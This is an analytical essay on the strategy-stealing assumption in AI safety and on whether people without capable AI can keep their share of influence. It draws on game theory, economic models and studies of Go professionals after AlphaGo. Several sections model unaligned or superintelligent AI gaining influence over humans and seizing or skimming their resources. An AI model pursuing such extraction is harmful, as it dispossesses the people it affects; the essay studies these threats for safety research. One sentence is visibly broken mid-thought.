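# The strategy-stealing assumption for people who lack capable AI

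## What the strategy-stealing assumption says and what it needs

The strategy-stealing assumption is a claim from AI safety research about who will influence the long-run future. Under the assumption, a group of people can keep its current share of the world's influence, because any plan a rival could use to gain influence is also open to a group of similar size. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put the claim in this form in 2019. He was considering a contest between humans and AI systems with their own goals, and he supposed that the humans would have good AI working for them.

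Many people may not have capable AI, meaning AI that can plan, negotiate, invest or persuade at least as well as skilled people. It costs money, and its makers can withhold it. A person, a small firm or a poor state may have none while its rivals have plenty. Such a group is unassisted, and its rivals are AI-equipped. Whether an unassisted group can keep its share, meaning its fraction of all resources and not the absolute amount it owns, is a different question from Christiano's. The answer depends on things he could take for granted.

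### A proof about a board game

The name comes from combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of two-player games without chance or hidden information. In the game of Hex, Red and Blue take turns colouring cells on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons. Red wins by joining the top of the board to the bottom with an unbroken red path, and Blue wins by joining left to right with a blue one. On a full board exactly one of them has such a path, so there are no draws. The mathematician John Nash observed that the player who moves first can always win. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) outlines his proof.

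Suppose the second player in Hex had a winning strategy, a rule with a winning reply to everything the opponent might do. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow the same rule as if she were the second player. If the rule's next move is a cell she already holds, she can place another stone anywhere. An extra stone never hurts a player in Hex, so both players would win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no winning strategy, and since Hex has no draws, the first player must have one.

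In Hex, the "stolen" strategy does not exist, and the first player learns that she can win but not where to play. *Hex Information*, a page from the International Computer Games Association, likewise notes that Nash proved a winning strategy exists but gave no clues to what it is. He wrote up the argument in 1952. The first explicit winning strategy for a small 7×7 board came fifty years later, and people usually play on 11×11.

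Bodwin and Grossman wanted to know whether this silence about the actual move is an accident of the proof. They studied a broad class of symmetrical games that includes Hex, and showed that finding a winning first move can be PSPACE-hard even when one certainly exists. (PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems.)

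The construction starts from a half-played Hex position. Earlier work had shown that deciding who wins such a position is PSPACE-complete. The new game uses two copies of the position and two extra tokens, r and b. A player wins by holding r with a Red path on either copy, b with a Blue path on both copies, or both tokens. The winning sets are the same for both players and a draw is impossible, so by Nash's argument some opening move wins. But taking b is a winning opening exactly when Blue wins the original Hex position, so a fast way to find a winning opening would also be a fast way to solve Hex positions and every other problem in PSPACE. This result applies to the class of games as a whole. In some of its games all first moves are equivalent by symmetry, so finding a winning one is trivial.

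A strategy can be available to a player who has no practical way to find it. Anyone who applies the strategy-stealing argument outside games therefore has to explain how a player would find the strategy.

### Christiano's version

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) begins with a world in which humans control 99% of resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI that does not share human aims, controls 1%. Jessica Taylor had argued that the humans could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI, by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI, and humanity should keep its 99%.

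The strategy-stealing assumption says that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible when its holder can decide later what to use it for, as with money or control of a company. Christiano needs the word "flexible" because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants only paperclips can commit its resources at once, while people have to gather resources that will still be useful after they have decided what they want.

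He thinks that plans for gathering money and other resources are the easiest to copy. An aligned AI, one that works for the people it serves, can do exactly what the unaligned one does, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead," because a trade's profit doesn't depend on how the trader intends to use it. Other plans are harder to copy. Collaborating with people who share one's values works better the more such people there are, so a majority can copy this method from a minority, but not the reverse. A parliament with obscure rules might also allow manoeuvres that favour one set of values and have no equivalent for people with other values.

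Christiano does not claim to have proved any of this. He calls the assumption "not really true" in substance, but close enough to the truth that people can act on it while they study how it might fail.

### Knowing a plan and being able to carry it out

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a short essay on a personal blog, states more plainly the conditions that copying has to meet. It has no byline but is probably by Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center. The same blog hosts *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which is written in the first person and listed under his name on LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* page.

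In the essay's example, a hedge fund with a million dollars hands $100,000 to a competitor by mistake. The fund could split the remaining $900,000 into nine funds of $100,000 and have each trade as the competitor does. Each should then earn about what the competitor earns, and the original owner keeps 90% of the combined wealth. The plan can fail because the owner doesn't know what the competitor is doing, since firms hide their methods. It can also fail because he knows but can't do it himself, if the competitor's returns come from a machine-learning model and he has no engineers who could build one. The essay's other example of the second problem is the Go program AlphaGo. A human player can know that AlphaGo searches through enormous numbers of possible continuations and still be unable to do the same.

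Knowledge of a strategy and the ability to carry it out can partly replace each other. A fund without engineers can't act on a description as thin as "My competitor trains a large model on market data". The competitor's source code and exact data would be enough, since running them takes little skill. A very able trader may need no description beyond "do the best thing to make money". An unassisted group lacks that ability, so it needs a very detailed description of the plan, which rivals try to keep secret.

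In the comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that an unaligned AI might follow a long-term plan that humans cannot observe or understand. If the humans' own AI does only what its users can follow and approve, it cannot adopt such a plan. Christiano replied that the aligned AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its plan, and would arrive at something equally good. He had never imagined it literally watching and copying the other AI. As in Hex, "stealing" a strategy means using one that the other side could have used.

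Wei Dai still objected that the unaligned AI searches for ways to reach one definite goal, while the aligned AI has no such goal to search with. Christiano answered that the aligned AI could look for plans that are useful for a wide variety of long-term goals, which is more or less what gathering flexible influence means. Wei Dai then gave the example of someone playing chess against a superhuman program. The player can see that the program is taking up better positions, but knowing this doesn't help, because the only way to do the same is to let a chess program of their own make every decision.

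The two of them left this unresolved, and for humans with aligned AI Christiano's reply has some force: a search procedure as good as the rival's should find plans as good as the rival's. An unassisted group has no use for the reply. It has no comparable search procedure, so literal copying of what it can see is most of what remains, and literal copying is what Christiano said he did not mean. Nor does it have the way out in the chess example, since there is no program to hand the game over to. Wei Dai's objection, which is debatable in the setting where he made it, seems to me-free readers of the exchange

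Wei Dai's objection is debatable in the setting where he made it, but it applies in full to people who have no AI.

### The failures that bear on unassisted people

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, five of which matter most here. The other six concern changes in values between generations, institutions with their own agendas, the physical vulnerability of humans, threats in bargaining, recklessness, and simulated civilisations.

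Christiano lists alignment first and considers it the most important requirement. If people can build smart AI but cannot make it serve them, then "build a really smart AI" works only for people whose goals match the AI's. People without capable AI have a similar problem even when the AI is perfectly aligned, because it may be aligned with someone else. Christiano's argument assumes an aligned AI does the copying, so it doesn't cover a group without one. Such a group's share of influence need not collapse, but the general argument gives no reason to expect the group to keep its share, so each kind of plan needs to be examined separately.

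Two of the failures concern persuasion. If an AI does "whatever Paul wants", a rival can capture its resources by changing what Paul wants, without tampering with the AI. Christiano calls this persuasion as fragility. People could defend themselves by talking to others only under tight controls, but few would accept such restrictions. An unassisted person is even more exposed, because she decides alone what to do with her money and vote and has no AI to check what she hears.

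The related problem of asymmetric persuasion arises because some views are easier to spread than others. A simple ideology may win converts where a subtle one cannot, and people with subtle values cannot copy the method. Christiano ranks this above fragility because it matters even before powerful AI exists. He describes a difference between messages, but when only one side has capable AI, the two sides also differ in their skill at persuasion.

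The assumption could also fail if AI systems coordinate better than humans. AI systems whose values are easy to state might strike explicit compromises and act as an efficient bloc, while humans fail to form 99 blocs to match. Christiano is not very worried about this, because people can divide the proceeds of a joint venture, vote on its use, rely on trusted parties, or hold lotteries that concentrate influence in one winner. People without AI can use these remedies too, although they may negotiate worse terms.

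The last of the five is spending on other things. If the AI puts all of its 1% into influencing the future and humans put in a tenth of their 99%, the AI accounts for about 9% of the total effort, which Christiano rounds to 10%. He regards this as a one-time advantage that a majority might recover, for example by taxing savers. The problem is worse for poor people, because food and rent leave them little choice about how much to save.

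Taxing savers is an example of a broader option that Christiano raises in his conclusion. A large coalition can stop a minority from doing something bad instead of copying it. This may be the most useful point in the post for people without AI, because passing a law against a practice takes less skill than matching it. The coalition still has to be united enough to act and understand enough to recognise what needs stopping. A country or firm that is itself a small minority cannot use this option alone.

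Many readers think Christiano is too generous to his own assumption. (His exact words are that strategy-stealing "isn't really true"; the earlier quotation was slightly wrong.) A poll attached to the post asked readers how likely the assumption is to be a good enough approximation to act on. The 23 answers range from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave 20%. These are volunteers' guesses. One commenter under *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) accepted most of Christiano's details but concluded that the assumption is more or less totally false and not worth further thought. He and Christiano list much the same obstacles but disagree about their combined effect.

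### Growth gaps and fixed delays

How much a group loses by copying badly depends on whether it grows more slowly or merely later. Suppose that two groups start with equal wealth, and that one grows 3 percentage points a year faster than the other, with continuous compounding. After *t* years the slower group's share is

1 / (1 + e^(0.03*t*)).

After 30 years the exponential is about 2.46 and the slower group's share is 29%. The common growth rate drops out of the formula, so the slower group can get richer even as its share falls. If it grows at 5% a year and its rival at 8%, its wealth multiplies by about 4.5 over those 30 years while its share falls from 50% to 29%.

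Now suppose that the second group follows the first group's path exactly, four months late, and that both grow at 20% a year. It stands still for four months and then keeps pace. Its share is

1 / (1 + e^(0.20 × 1/3)),

or about 48%, and time does not appear in the formula. The rates are illustrative, but the contrast does not depend on them.

| Years | Share with growth 3 points slower | Share with a four-month delay |
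|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 48% |
| 10 | 43% | 48% |
| 30 | 29% | 48% |
| 100 | 5% | 48% |

For the first two years the slow grower is ahead of the late copier, so a short record can make the worse position look better. A large head start only delays the point at which a faster grower catches up. In Christiano's opening example, a minority with 1% of resources and a lasting 3-point advantage in annual growth rate would catch up with the other 99% in about 153 years. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives a faster example, in which one investor triples his money every year and another doubles hers. If they start with equal amounts, her share is below 12% after five years, and in the limit the fastest grower owns nearly everything.

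A delay does little harm only if it stays fixed and growth is moderate. At 20% growth, a two-year delay leaves the copier with a 40% share. If the delay lengthens by a month every year, because each new plan takes longer to understand than the last, the copier in effect grows about 1.7 points a year more slowly, and its share falls toward zero. Spending works the same way. According to Christiano, people who set aside a tenth of their wealth once and leave it to grow suffer a one-time loss. If people must draw on their savings every year to live, their wealth keeps growing more slowly than other people's.

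## What game theory says about a group that can only copy

Christiano's picture of humans splitting into 99 groups draws on a result that Jessica Taylor proved for a simple kind of game. The result guarantees a large group its share but offers no guarantee to a small one. It also requires that every player can make the same moves, which people without capable AI cannot count on.

### Taylor's two theorems

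In Taylor's game, *n* players each choose an action from the same list, and the rules then divide one unit of a prize among them, with no negative shares. The division may also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Each player belongs to exactly one coalition. A coalition follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing its members' actions and may involve chance. For instance, the members might toss a coin and all play "red" on heads and "blue" on tails.

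Taylor proved that a coalition can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, if it has at least that fraction of the players and knows the policies of everyone outside it. Here *k* is any whole number above 1. For example, suppose 75 of 100 players form one coalition and the other 25 form another, so that *k* is 4. The 75 divide into three blocks of 25, and each block adopts the policy of the 25 outsiders but makes its own random choices under that policy. The game now has four blocks of equal size that behave in the same way, and the rules treat all players alike, so each block has an expected share of 25%. The majority has three of the blocks, so its expected share is 75%.

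The majority doesn't have to be better organised than its opponents for this to work. If the 25 outsiders can agree on a secret in advance, each block of 25 must be able to do the same, but the three blocks don't need to share secrets with one another. Taylor thought this mattered because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

The argument doesn't work if the sizes are reversed and 25 players want to keep their quarter of the prize against a coalition of 75, because 25 players are too few to form even one block of 75. No other argument can replace it, because Taylor's other theorem shows that in some symmetric games, any majority can get arbitrarily close to the whole prize.

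In one such game, every player names a number from 1 to 100, and those who named the most popular number split the prize equally. The 75 secretly draw a number at random and all name it, so their number always wins. Each outsider has a 1 in 100 chance of naming it too, and would then split the prize with at least 75 others. An outsider's expected share is at most 1/100 × 1/76, so the 25 outsiders together expect at most about 0.33% of the prize. A longer list of numbers would make their share smaller.

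The 25 know their opponents' policy here ("draw a number and all name it"), but that doesn't help them unless they also know the number. So a minority that relies on copying has no general guarantee. If a single member of the majority leaked the number, all 25 could name it and get their 25% back. A coalition of 75 may be bad at keeping secrets, so the theorem does not show that minorities usually lose.

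The guarantee for majorities also has limits, as another contributor to the discussion showed in reply to Taylor. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, and those who choose the rarer colour split the prize. Two of them form a pair and choose one colour each. The other three do best to split two and one, which leaves one player from each group on the rarer colour. The three get half the prize although they are 60% of the players, and they can't do better even if they see the pair's choices first.

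A majority can lose a good deal when its size is not a multiple of the minority's. If one player defects from the 75 to the 25, the remaining 74 can form only two full blocks of 26, with 22 left over. In a version of the game with 26 colours, the 26 opponents take one colour each. The 74 cannot put three players on every colour, so on the rarest colours they have at most two players for each opponent. Their share is two thirds, exactly what Taylor's theorem guarantees, so no stronger guarantee holds in general. The loss may also fall unevenly within the majority. In the five-player game, two of the three could copy the pair and agree to split their winnings only with each other, leaving the fifth player with nothing.

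### The step that fails without AI

Each block gets the same expected share as the outsiders because it does what they do. If the 25 outsiders have capable AI and the 75 in the majority do not, the outsiders can take some actions that the majority cannot, so the blocks cannot follow the outsiders' policy even if they know every detail of it.

To see how much this can cost, suppose that players divide the prize in proportion to how effectively they act, and that an action taken with AI counts *w* times as much as one taken without it. If all 100 players have AI, the 75 can copy the 25 and keep 75%. If only the 25 have it, the majority's share is

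75 / (75 + 25*w*).

This is 50% when *w* is 3 and 23% when *w* is 10. The values of *w* are invented, but no majority short of everyone is safe from a large enough *w*.

Taylor noticed that copying can be difficult even among players of equal ability. The best way to gain resources depends on a player's position and what they already have, so one player's act may be useless to another. She proposed that an "action" in her game should stand for a way of turning one's own context into a strategy for gathering resources. She added that it isn't obvious how to read another player's policy in this form, and left the question open.

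A farmer with a good AI adviser plants rice in a wet field. His neighbour has a dry field and gains nothing by planting rice as well. To benefit, the neighbour would have to copy how the adviser matches crops to fields, which is the adviser's skill. On Taylor's reading of "action", then, two sides with the same actions have much the same ability, so her theorem assumes the ability that an unassisted group lacks.

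In some contests, the AI-equipped side's best policy consists of acts that anyone can perform, in a situation that everyone shares. An unassisted majority can still copy that policy, so Taylor's proof applies unchanged.

### When imitation is hard to beat

An unassisted person can still imitate, in the narrow sense of repeating an action that worked for someone else, and this works better than one might expect. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) starts from an experiment in which people played against computer programs in a Cournot duopoly, a market where two firms choose how much to produce and their total output sets the price. On average, the people easily beat every program except one, which copied the output of whichever player had earned more in the previous round.

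The three economists then asked how badly such a rule could do. Two players play a symmetric game repeatedly. The imitator copies the opponent's last act if it earned strictly more than his own, and otherwise repeats his own. (The journal version, *Unbeatable imitation* (2012), calls this rule by the more exact name "imitate-if-better".) The opponent knows the rule and the imitator's first act, plans ahead without limit, never makes a mistake, and cares only about the gap between the two players' earnings. No AI could be a tougher opponent, so whatever protects the imitator here would also protect him against a very capable AI in the same game.

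Duersch and his co-authors call imitation "essentially unbeatable" if the opponent's total lead never exceeds the largest lead possible in a single round, even over infinitely many rounds. If the lead can grow without limit, imitation is subject to a "money pump".

The paper's first example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Both earn 3 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver earns 1 and the other earns 4. Suppose the imitator starts by swerving and the opponent goes straight, which gives her a lead of 3. The imitator goes straight in the next round and never stops, because the opponent cannot earn more than he does in any round where he goes straight. Her lead therefore never grows beyond 3. The same reasoning covers every symmetric game with two acts. If the first act beats the second, the second cannot also beat the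 first, so the opponent can outscore the imitator in only one round.

Imitation is also essentially unbeatable in public goods games, even though players have many possible actions. Both players get the same benefit from their joint contributions, so their earnings differ only by what each contributed. The opponent can contribute nothing and get ahead by the amount of the imitator's contribution, but the imitator then contributes nothing either. Neither gets any benefit from then on, so imitation protects the imitator's share but can leave him much poorer than he was at the start.

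In rock-paper-scissors, the imitator loses without limit. If he starts with rock, the opponent plays paper. He switches to paper and she plays scissors, then he switches to scissors and she plays rock, so she wins every round. Duersch and colleagues prove that, in games with finitely many acts, imitation is vulnerable to a money pump like this exactly when the game contains a set of acts in which every act loses to some other act in the set.

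If such a set exists and the imitator's act is in it, the opponent can play another act from the set that beats his. He copies it, and she again has an act in the set that beats his new one, so her lead keeps growing. Conversely, suppose that the opponent can increase her lead for ever. The number of acts is finite, so she must eventually repeat herself. She can skip any round in which she gains nothing, because the imitator doesn't change his act after it. She can therefore follow a loop in which each act beats the one before it, and the acts in that loop form such a set.

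Many standard economic games contain no such loop. Imitation is essentially unbeatable in simple versions of price and quantity competition between two firms, in arms races, and when two users draw on a common resource. In a contest where rivals spend money to win a fixed prize, the opponent's lead may exceed the most he could gain in one round, but it remains finite. The imitator suffers a one-time loss, like a copier with a fixed delay. In games where every plan has a counter, an imitator can keep losing, so an AI-equipped rival who recognises one has good reason to steer him into such a game.

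These results all concern two players and can fail when there is a third. In the paper's counterexample, three firms sell the same product, which costs 10 a unit to make and sells for 100 minus their total output. One firm copies whichever of the three earned the most in the previous round. The other two know this and cooperate. In the first round they produce 22.5 units each while the imitator produces nothing, and each earns 1,012.5. In the next round the imitator copies their output of 22.5, while one of the two produces 68 units and the other produces nothing. The price falls just below cost, so the idle firm does best with a profit of zero. The imitator then copies the idle firm and produces nothing, and the first round repeats.

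When the two firms take turns flooding the market over four rounds, each earns 1,991 and the imitator loses 22.5. Two clever rivals can do this if they trust each other, but a single one cannot in a two-firm market with the same demand and costs. The three-firm case is more realistic for an unassisted firm with several AI-equipped competitors.

Small changes to the rule matter too. Suppose two firms sell identical goods and the imitator copies his rival after ties as well as after losses. If both start by charging a price equal to cost, neither makes a profit. When the rival raises her price, they still tie at zero profit, so he copies the increase. She then undercuts him step by step until the price is back at cost, and starts again.

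Besides avoiding such traps, the imitator has to see what his rival did and what it earned, be in the same position, and be able to do the same thing. When all these conditions hold, a smarter rival can gain very little from him through intelligence alone.

### Permission to read the strategy

If rivals usually hide their plans, a law could require them to disclose those plans. In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, Ismail (2022) studied an extreme form of disclosure: a human competitor may read an AI's source code and copy its strategy at any point in a game, but may not change the code. He concluded that under two further conditions, no AI could count as superhuman.

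The human in Ismail's model must be rational, meaning that she always chooses the best reply to the strategy she has read. She must also have what he calls freedom of the mind, meaning that the AI has no digital copy of her brain with which to predict her. He defines an AI as superhuman if it beats her in at least one game, loses to her in none, and never plays in a way that looks below average to human experts.

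The proof needs only one game in which the AI fails, and Ismail uses the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The total payoff grows each time one of them continues, but the player whose turn it is always does better by stopping than by letting the other stop next. Someone who reasons backwards from the last turn will therefore stop on the first. In experiments with long versions of the game, people overwhelmingly continue at first and earn more as a result. An AI that usually stops at once would play worse than the average person and so fail to meet the definition. But if it tends to continue, a human who has read its plan can stop just before it would and take the larger payoff. The players also swap roles, so neither benefits from moving first.

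Ismail's human reads the AI's strategy to exploit it and gets more than the AI does, while the blocks in Taylor's majority adopt the strategy and get the same. But Ismail assumes a great deal about what she can do. Finding the best reply to a known strategy is easy in the centipede game, but in chess she would need a program of her own, as in Wei Dai's example. Ismail allows for an AI that comes with the most powerful supercomputer of its time, and someone who can run a copy of that is no longer unassisted. His definition of "superhuman" is also very strict. It would exclude an AI that loses to people in the centipede game but beats them in every market and negotiation, so falling short of it would do little to help the AI's human rivals.

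He states that the result fails without any one of the conditions. A human who cannot read the code has to guess, one who isn't rational may reply badly, and one whom the AI can predict may lose everywhere. He therefore recommends that governments make research on such AI widely accessible and strictly regulate the digital cloning of brains. Wider access to the research would help only people who have the skill and the machines to use it.

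### Keeping something without copying

A weaker party may also keep part of what it has because the stronger party benefits from not taking everything. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies this idea to AI that far exceeds human abilities and gives no weight to human welfare. In Thompson's example, the AI has a use for zinc, which humans own and produce. The AI is too strong for any government to punish, but other AIs of equal strength control neighbouring areas, and people can move some of their production there.

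In each period the AI can take everything, take a moderate amount, or pay the market price. Let *S* be its gain from taking everything, *T* its gain from the moderate amount (Thompson calls this skimming), and *s* what it can still take in each later period once people have fled. Thompson assumes that *S* is larger than *T*, that *T* is larger than *s*, and that paying brings the AI least of all. People leave for good if the AI ever takes everything. If one unit in the next period is worth δ units now, with δ between 0 and 1, skimming for ever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and taking everything at the outset is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The AI does at least as well by skimming when

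δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, this holds whenever δ is at least one half. A moderately patient AI leaves people something, though they are worse off than if it had paid them.

The threat to leave works only if the neighbouring AI takes less from newcomers than the local one would take by seizing everything. Thompson assumes that it does, perhaps because the neighbour has less use for zinc. He then removes the exit and derives the same inequality another way. People who expect to lose everything stop producing much, so a patient AI "taxes" them instead, which keeps their output high. Finally, he supposes that the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on, leaving little to steal, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. It will pay if it is patient enough and values the goods more than what it would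 get by ignoring people. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that is both impatient and immune to punishment, and people who cannot leave.

This argument depends mostly on the assumption that *T* exceeds *s*. If the AI could seize the mines and work them itself, so that *s* were 7 while *T* was still 6, δ would have to be at least 4/3, and no amount of patience would be enough. Thompson expects otherwise because of comparative advantage, since the AI may have better uses for its computing power than digging zinc. He also suggests that people could bribe a self-sufficient AI to limit the damage it does to them. The main question is thus whether the stronger party needs the weaker one's future output, which a second model addresses directly.

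*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an AI and a human population that bargain over one unit of resources. The AI reaches full productivity only if humans get enough to sustain their work and institutions. Otherwise its productivity is only a fraction θ of that level, so θ measures how well the AI can manage without people. The AI's output is proportional to 1 − *x* if it leaves people a share *x* and they cooperate, and to θ if it keeps everything and works alone. An AI that does not care about people will therefore leave them less than 1 − θ. The AI's capability multiplies both outputs equally, so it does not affect this limit.

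People also need some minimum share to be as well off as they were before AI. In the version of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need a fifth of them. An AI with θ = 0.7 could leave them up to 30%, so an agreement that benefits both sides is possible. An AI with θ = 0.9 would leave them at most 10%, so no such agreement exists. A credible threat of damage can raise the limit. If people could destroy 15% of what the AI could produce at full strength, an AI with θ = 0.9 would accept any share for them below 25%. But the same amount of damage is a smaller fraction of a more capable AI's output, so the threat weakens unless people's power to do harm grows as fast as that output.

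The limit is also a maximum, and people may get less. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power leaves them either what keeps them working or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is better for them. Both may be less than they had before AI. Competition between AIs for human partners pushes the human share up towards 1 − θ but no further, which limits how much rivalry among the strong, as in Thompson's model, can help the weak once the strong hardly need them.

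Mohseni assumes that θ rises as AI becomes more capable, but acknowledges that it might not if new kinds of work for people keep appearing. The model also applies when AI remains a tool and an unassisted group faces people who have AI. The stronger party is then the people who control the AI, and the question is how much they need everyone else.

What each group of workers gets depends on competition between groups as well as on how much the stronger side needs human work in total. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have without an agreement, however badly the AI needs the input. In a worked example, a small elite that controls computing and its supply chain stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent of people. The rest of the population, which has less bargaining power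 and more to lose from conflict, becomes worse off than before AI much earlier, unless the AI or whoever controls it cares about them a good deal. Suppliers who jointly control an input avoid undercutting one another, so people whose work is interchangeable would have to bargain as one group to benefit from the AI's need for their work.

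## Go players after AlphaGo: what people could copy from a stronger machine

An imitator in a simple game can repeat his opponent's last move exactly. In most contests the situation has changed by the time he acts, so he also has to judge whether the move still fits. The board game Go provides the best record of how well people can do this. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, by four games to one. Professionals have studied with such programs ever since, but tournament rules forbid them to consult one during a match, so they have to rely on what they remember.

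### What a player can memorise and what she would have to compute

AlphaGo combines search with neural networks, which are programs whose settings come from training on examples. One network proposes a few promising moves in the current position, and another estimates which side is likely to win from there. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts how this approach built on earlier networks that predicted human players' moves. The search tries a promising move, a likely reply, an answer to that reply and so on, through a huge number of continuations. It mostly explores lines that look good, and AlphaGo plays the move it has explored most often.

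A player can memorise good moves for common positions, but this soon becomes impractical because the first two stones alone can be placed in 361 × 360, or about 130,000, different ways. With practice, she may also absorb some of the machine's judgement and learn to see at a glance that one arrangement of stones is stronger than another, but she cannot search through possible moves on anything like the machine's scale.

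The program's output also leaves out the idea behind a move, which a learner would want to know. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) makes this point about chess engines, whose evaluations show only which move the engine rates highest. A player who sees only the move has to guess the idea, and a wrong guess will mislead her in the next position.

### Seeing the moves and questioning the program

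For a year and a half after the match, professionals could see AlphaGo's moves but could not query the program. DeepMind released a set of AlphaGo's games against itself, then retired the program, and players argued about the reasons for its strange moves. In October 2017 the open-source program Leela Zero appeared, and study tools soon followed. These showed the program's candidate moves in any position, the winning chances after each, and the predicted continuation. A player could also try her own move and see how the program would exploit it.

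*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) used these two dates to separate the effect of watching a program play from the effect of asking it for moves. The study covered 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played against one another between January 2014 and March 2020. It compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move Leela Zero chose in the same position. If the program's move gives a player a 54% chance and her own move gives her 51%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 points.

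The gap hardly changed while players had only AlphaGo's games to study. It fell markedly once they had the study tools, but only over the first 50 moves. Between moves 51 and 140, when groups of stones fight across the board, the later games were no better than the earlier ones. Shin and his colleagues suspect that this phase is too complex, and varies too much between matches, for players to find principles they can reuse.

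Players in military service provided a comparison group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months, and players who were in the army when the programs arrived had neither the time nor the computers to study with the programs. Their gap did not change. The other players' gap shrank, relative to theirs, by a statistically insignificant 0.08 points a move in the AlphaGo-only period and by 0.28 points after the open tools came out. Army life alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since players who served in 2015, before any program was this strong, showed no significant change relative to their colleagues.

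Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from a machine's reasoning and gain little from its actions alone. The data are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. The estimate for the AlphaGo-only period is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the later one. The later tools also revealed more about how the program chose its moves and let every player check her own games as often as she liked, and either change could have contributed to the later effect.

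People without capable AI are more like Go players in the AlphaGo-only period, before professionals could run Leela Zero at home. They may see some of what a stronger rival does, but they can't ask the rival's AI about their own situation. A professional with Leela Zero has capable AI while she studies and lacks it only while she plays.

### Which moves improved, and for whom

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) measured the opening in more detail, scoring the first thirty moves of 24,973 games played by 1,241 professionals from several countries between 2015 and 2019. The researchers date the change to February 2017, when an earlier program named Leela adopted AlphaGo's methods. Before then, the average professional move gave up 2.47 points of winning chance compared with the program's choice. Afterwards the loss was 0.756 points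 smaller, a drop of about 30%.

Players could see Leela's answers from the day it was released, but they took years to absorb them. Their improvement was about 0.2 points in the first quarter after the release and grew by a little over 0.1 points in each quarter that followed. This slow pace may partly explain why Shin and colleagues saw so little change before October 2017.

The remaining gap was still decisive. If losses of 1.7 points a move simply add up, each player's fifteen moves in this phase would cost a human about 26 points. By move 30, a player who began level with the machine would have about one chance in four of winning. Choi and colleagues write that even the top professionals have no chance of winning against these programs.

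Much of what players learned seems to have been particular moves. Players under 27 improved more than older players, and their lead was largest in how often they played the program's first choice, smaller for its top three choices and smallest for its top five, as one would expect if they had memorised the best move. Their advantage in move quality was 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. If those averages count every move equally, about two thirds of the total advantage came from those first 30 moves, and the advantage after that averaged only about 0.02 points a move.

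Players learned from the program only if it was better than they were. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program well below professional level. They contrast this with an earlier study by Gaessler and Piezunka, in which the chess computers of the 1970s to 1990s helped only people who played worse than the computers. An outdated AI may therefore still teach someone with little skill in a subject, though an expert would learn nothing from it.

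Older professionals also improved on average, but by less than younger ones, and they won a smaller share of the games between the two groups. The younger group won 53.1% of these games in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. With other factors held constant, the estimated rise is 2.4 points.

### The same few openings

Go players have always memorised standard sequences for the corners of the board, known as joseki. A good joseki leaves both sides with equal chances, so neither has a reason to avoid it. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) counted how often professionals used each joseki in games from 2003 to 2021, defining each as the first eight alternating moves in a corner.

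The old favourites disappeared almost at once. The pattern that became the most popular rose from almost no use before 2017 to 18.7% of play soon after. The combined share of the four most common patterns rose from about 8–13% to as much as 37%. A standard index of concentration, the sum of the squared shares, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to professionals going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

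By 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns that the top tenth of players started, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think strong players copy more because the programs give no reasons, and only a strong player can work out how to continue once the memorised sequence ends. But the same team's earlier study found that weaker professionals improved their move quality slightly more, by up to 49.3% compared with 44.8% for the best. Both results can be right, since the weaker players had more mistakes to correct.

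Because the machine has in effect worked out these corner sequences in advance, players now spend less time on them and more on the later stages, for which nobody can prepare. Chess has a similar division between prepared and unprepared play. According to *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025), expert human players rely heavily on familiar opening positions, whereas an engine with enough computing power can manage without them and doesn't need to simplify the game when it leaves them.

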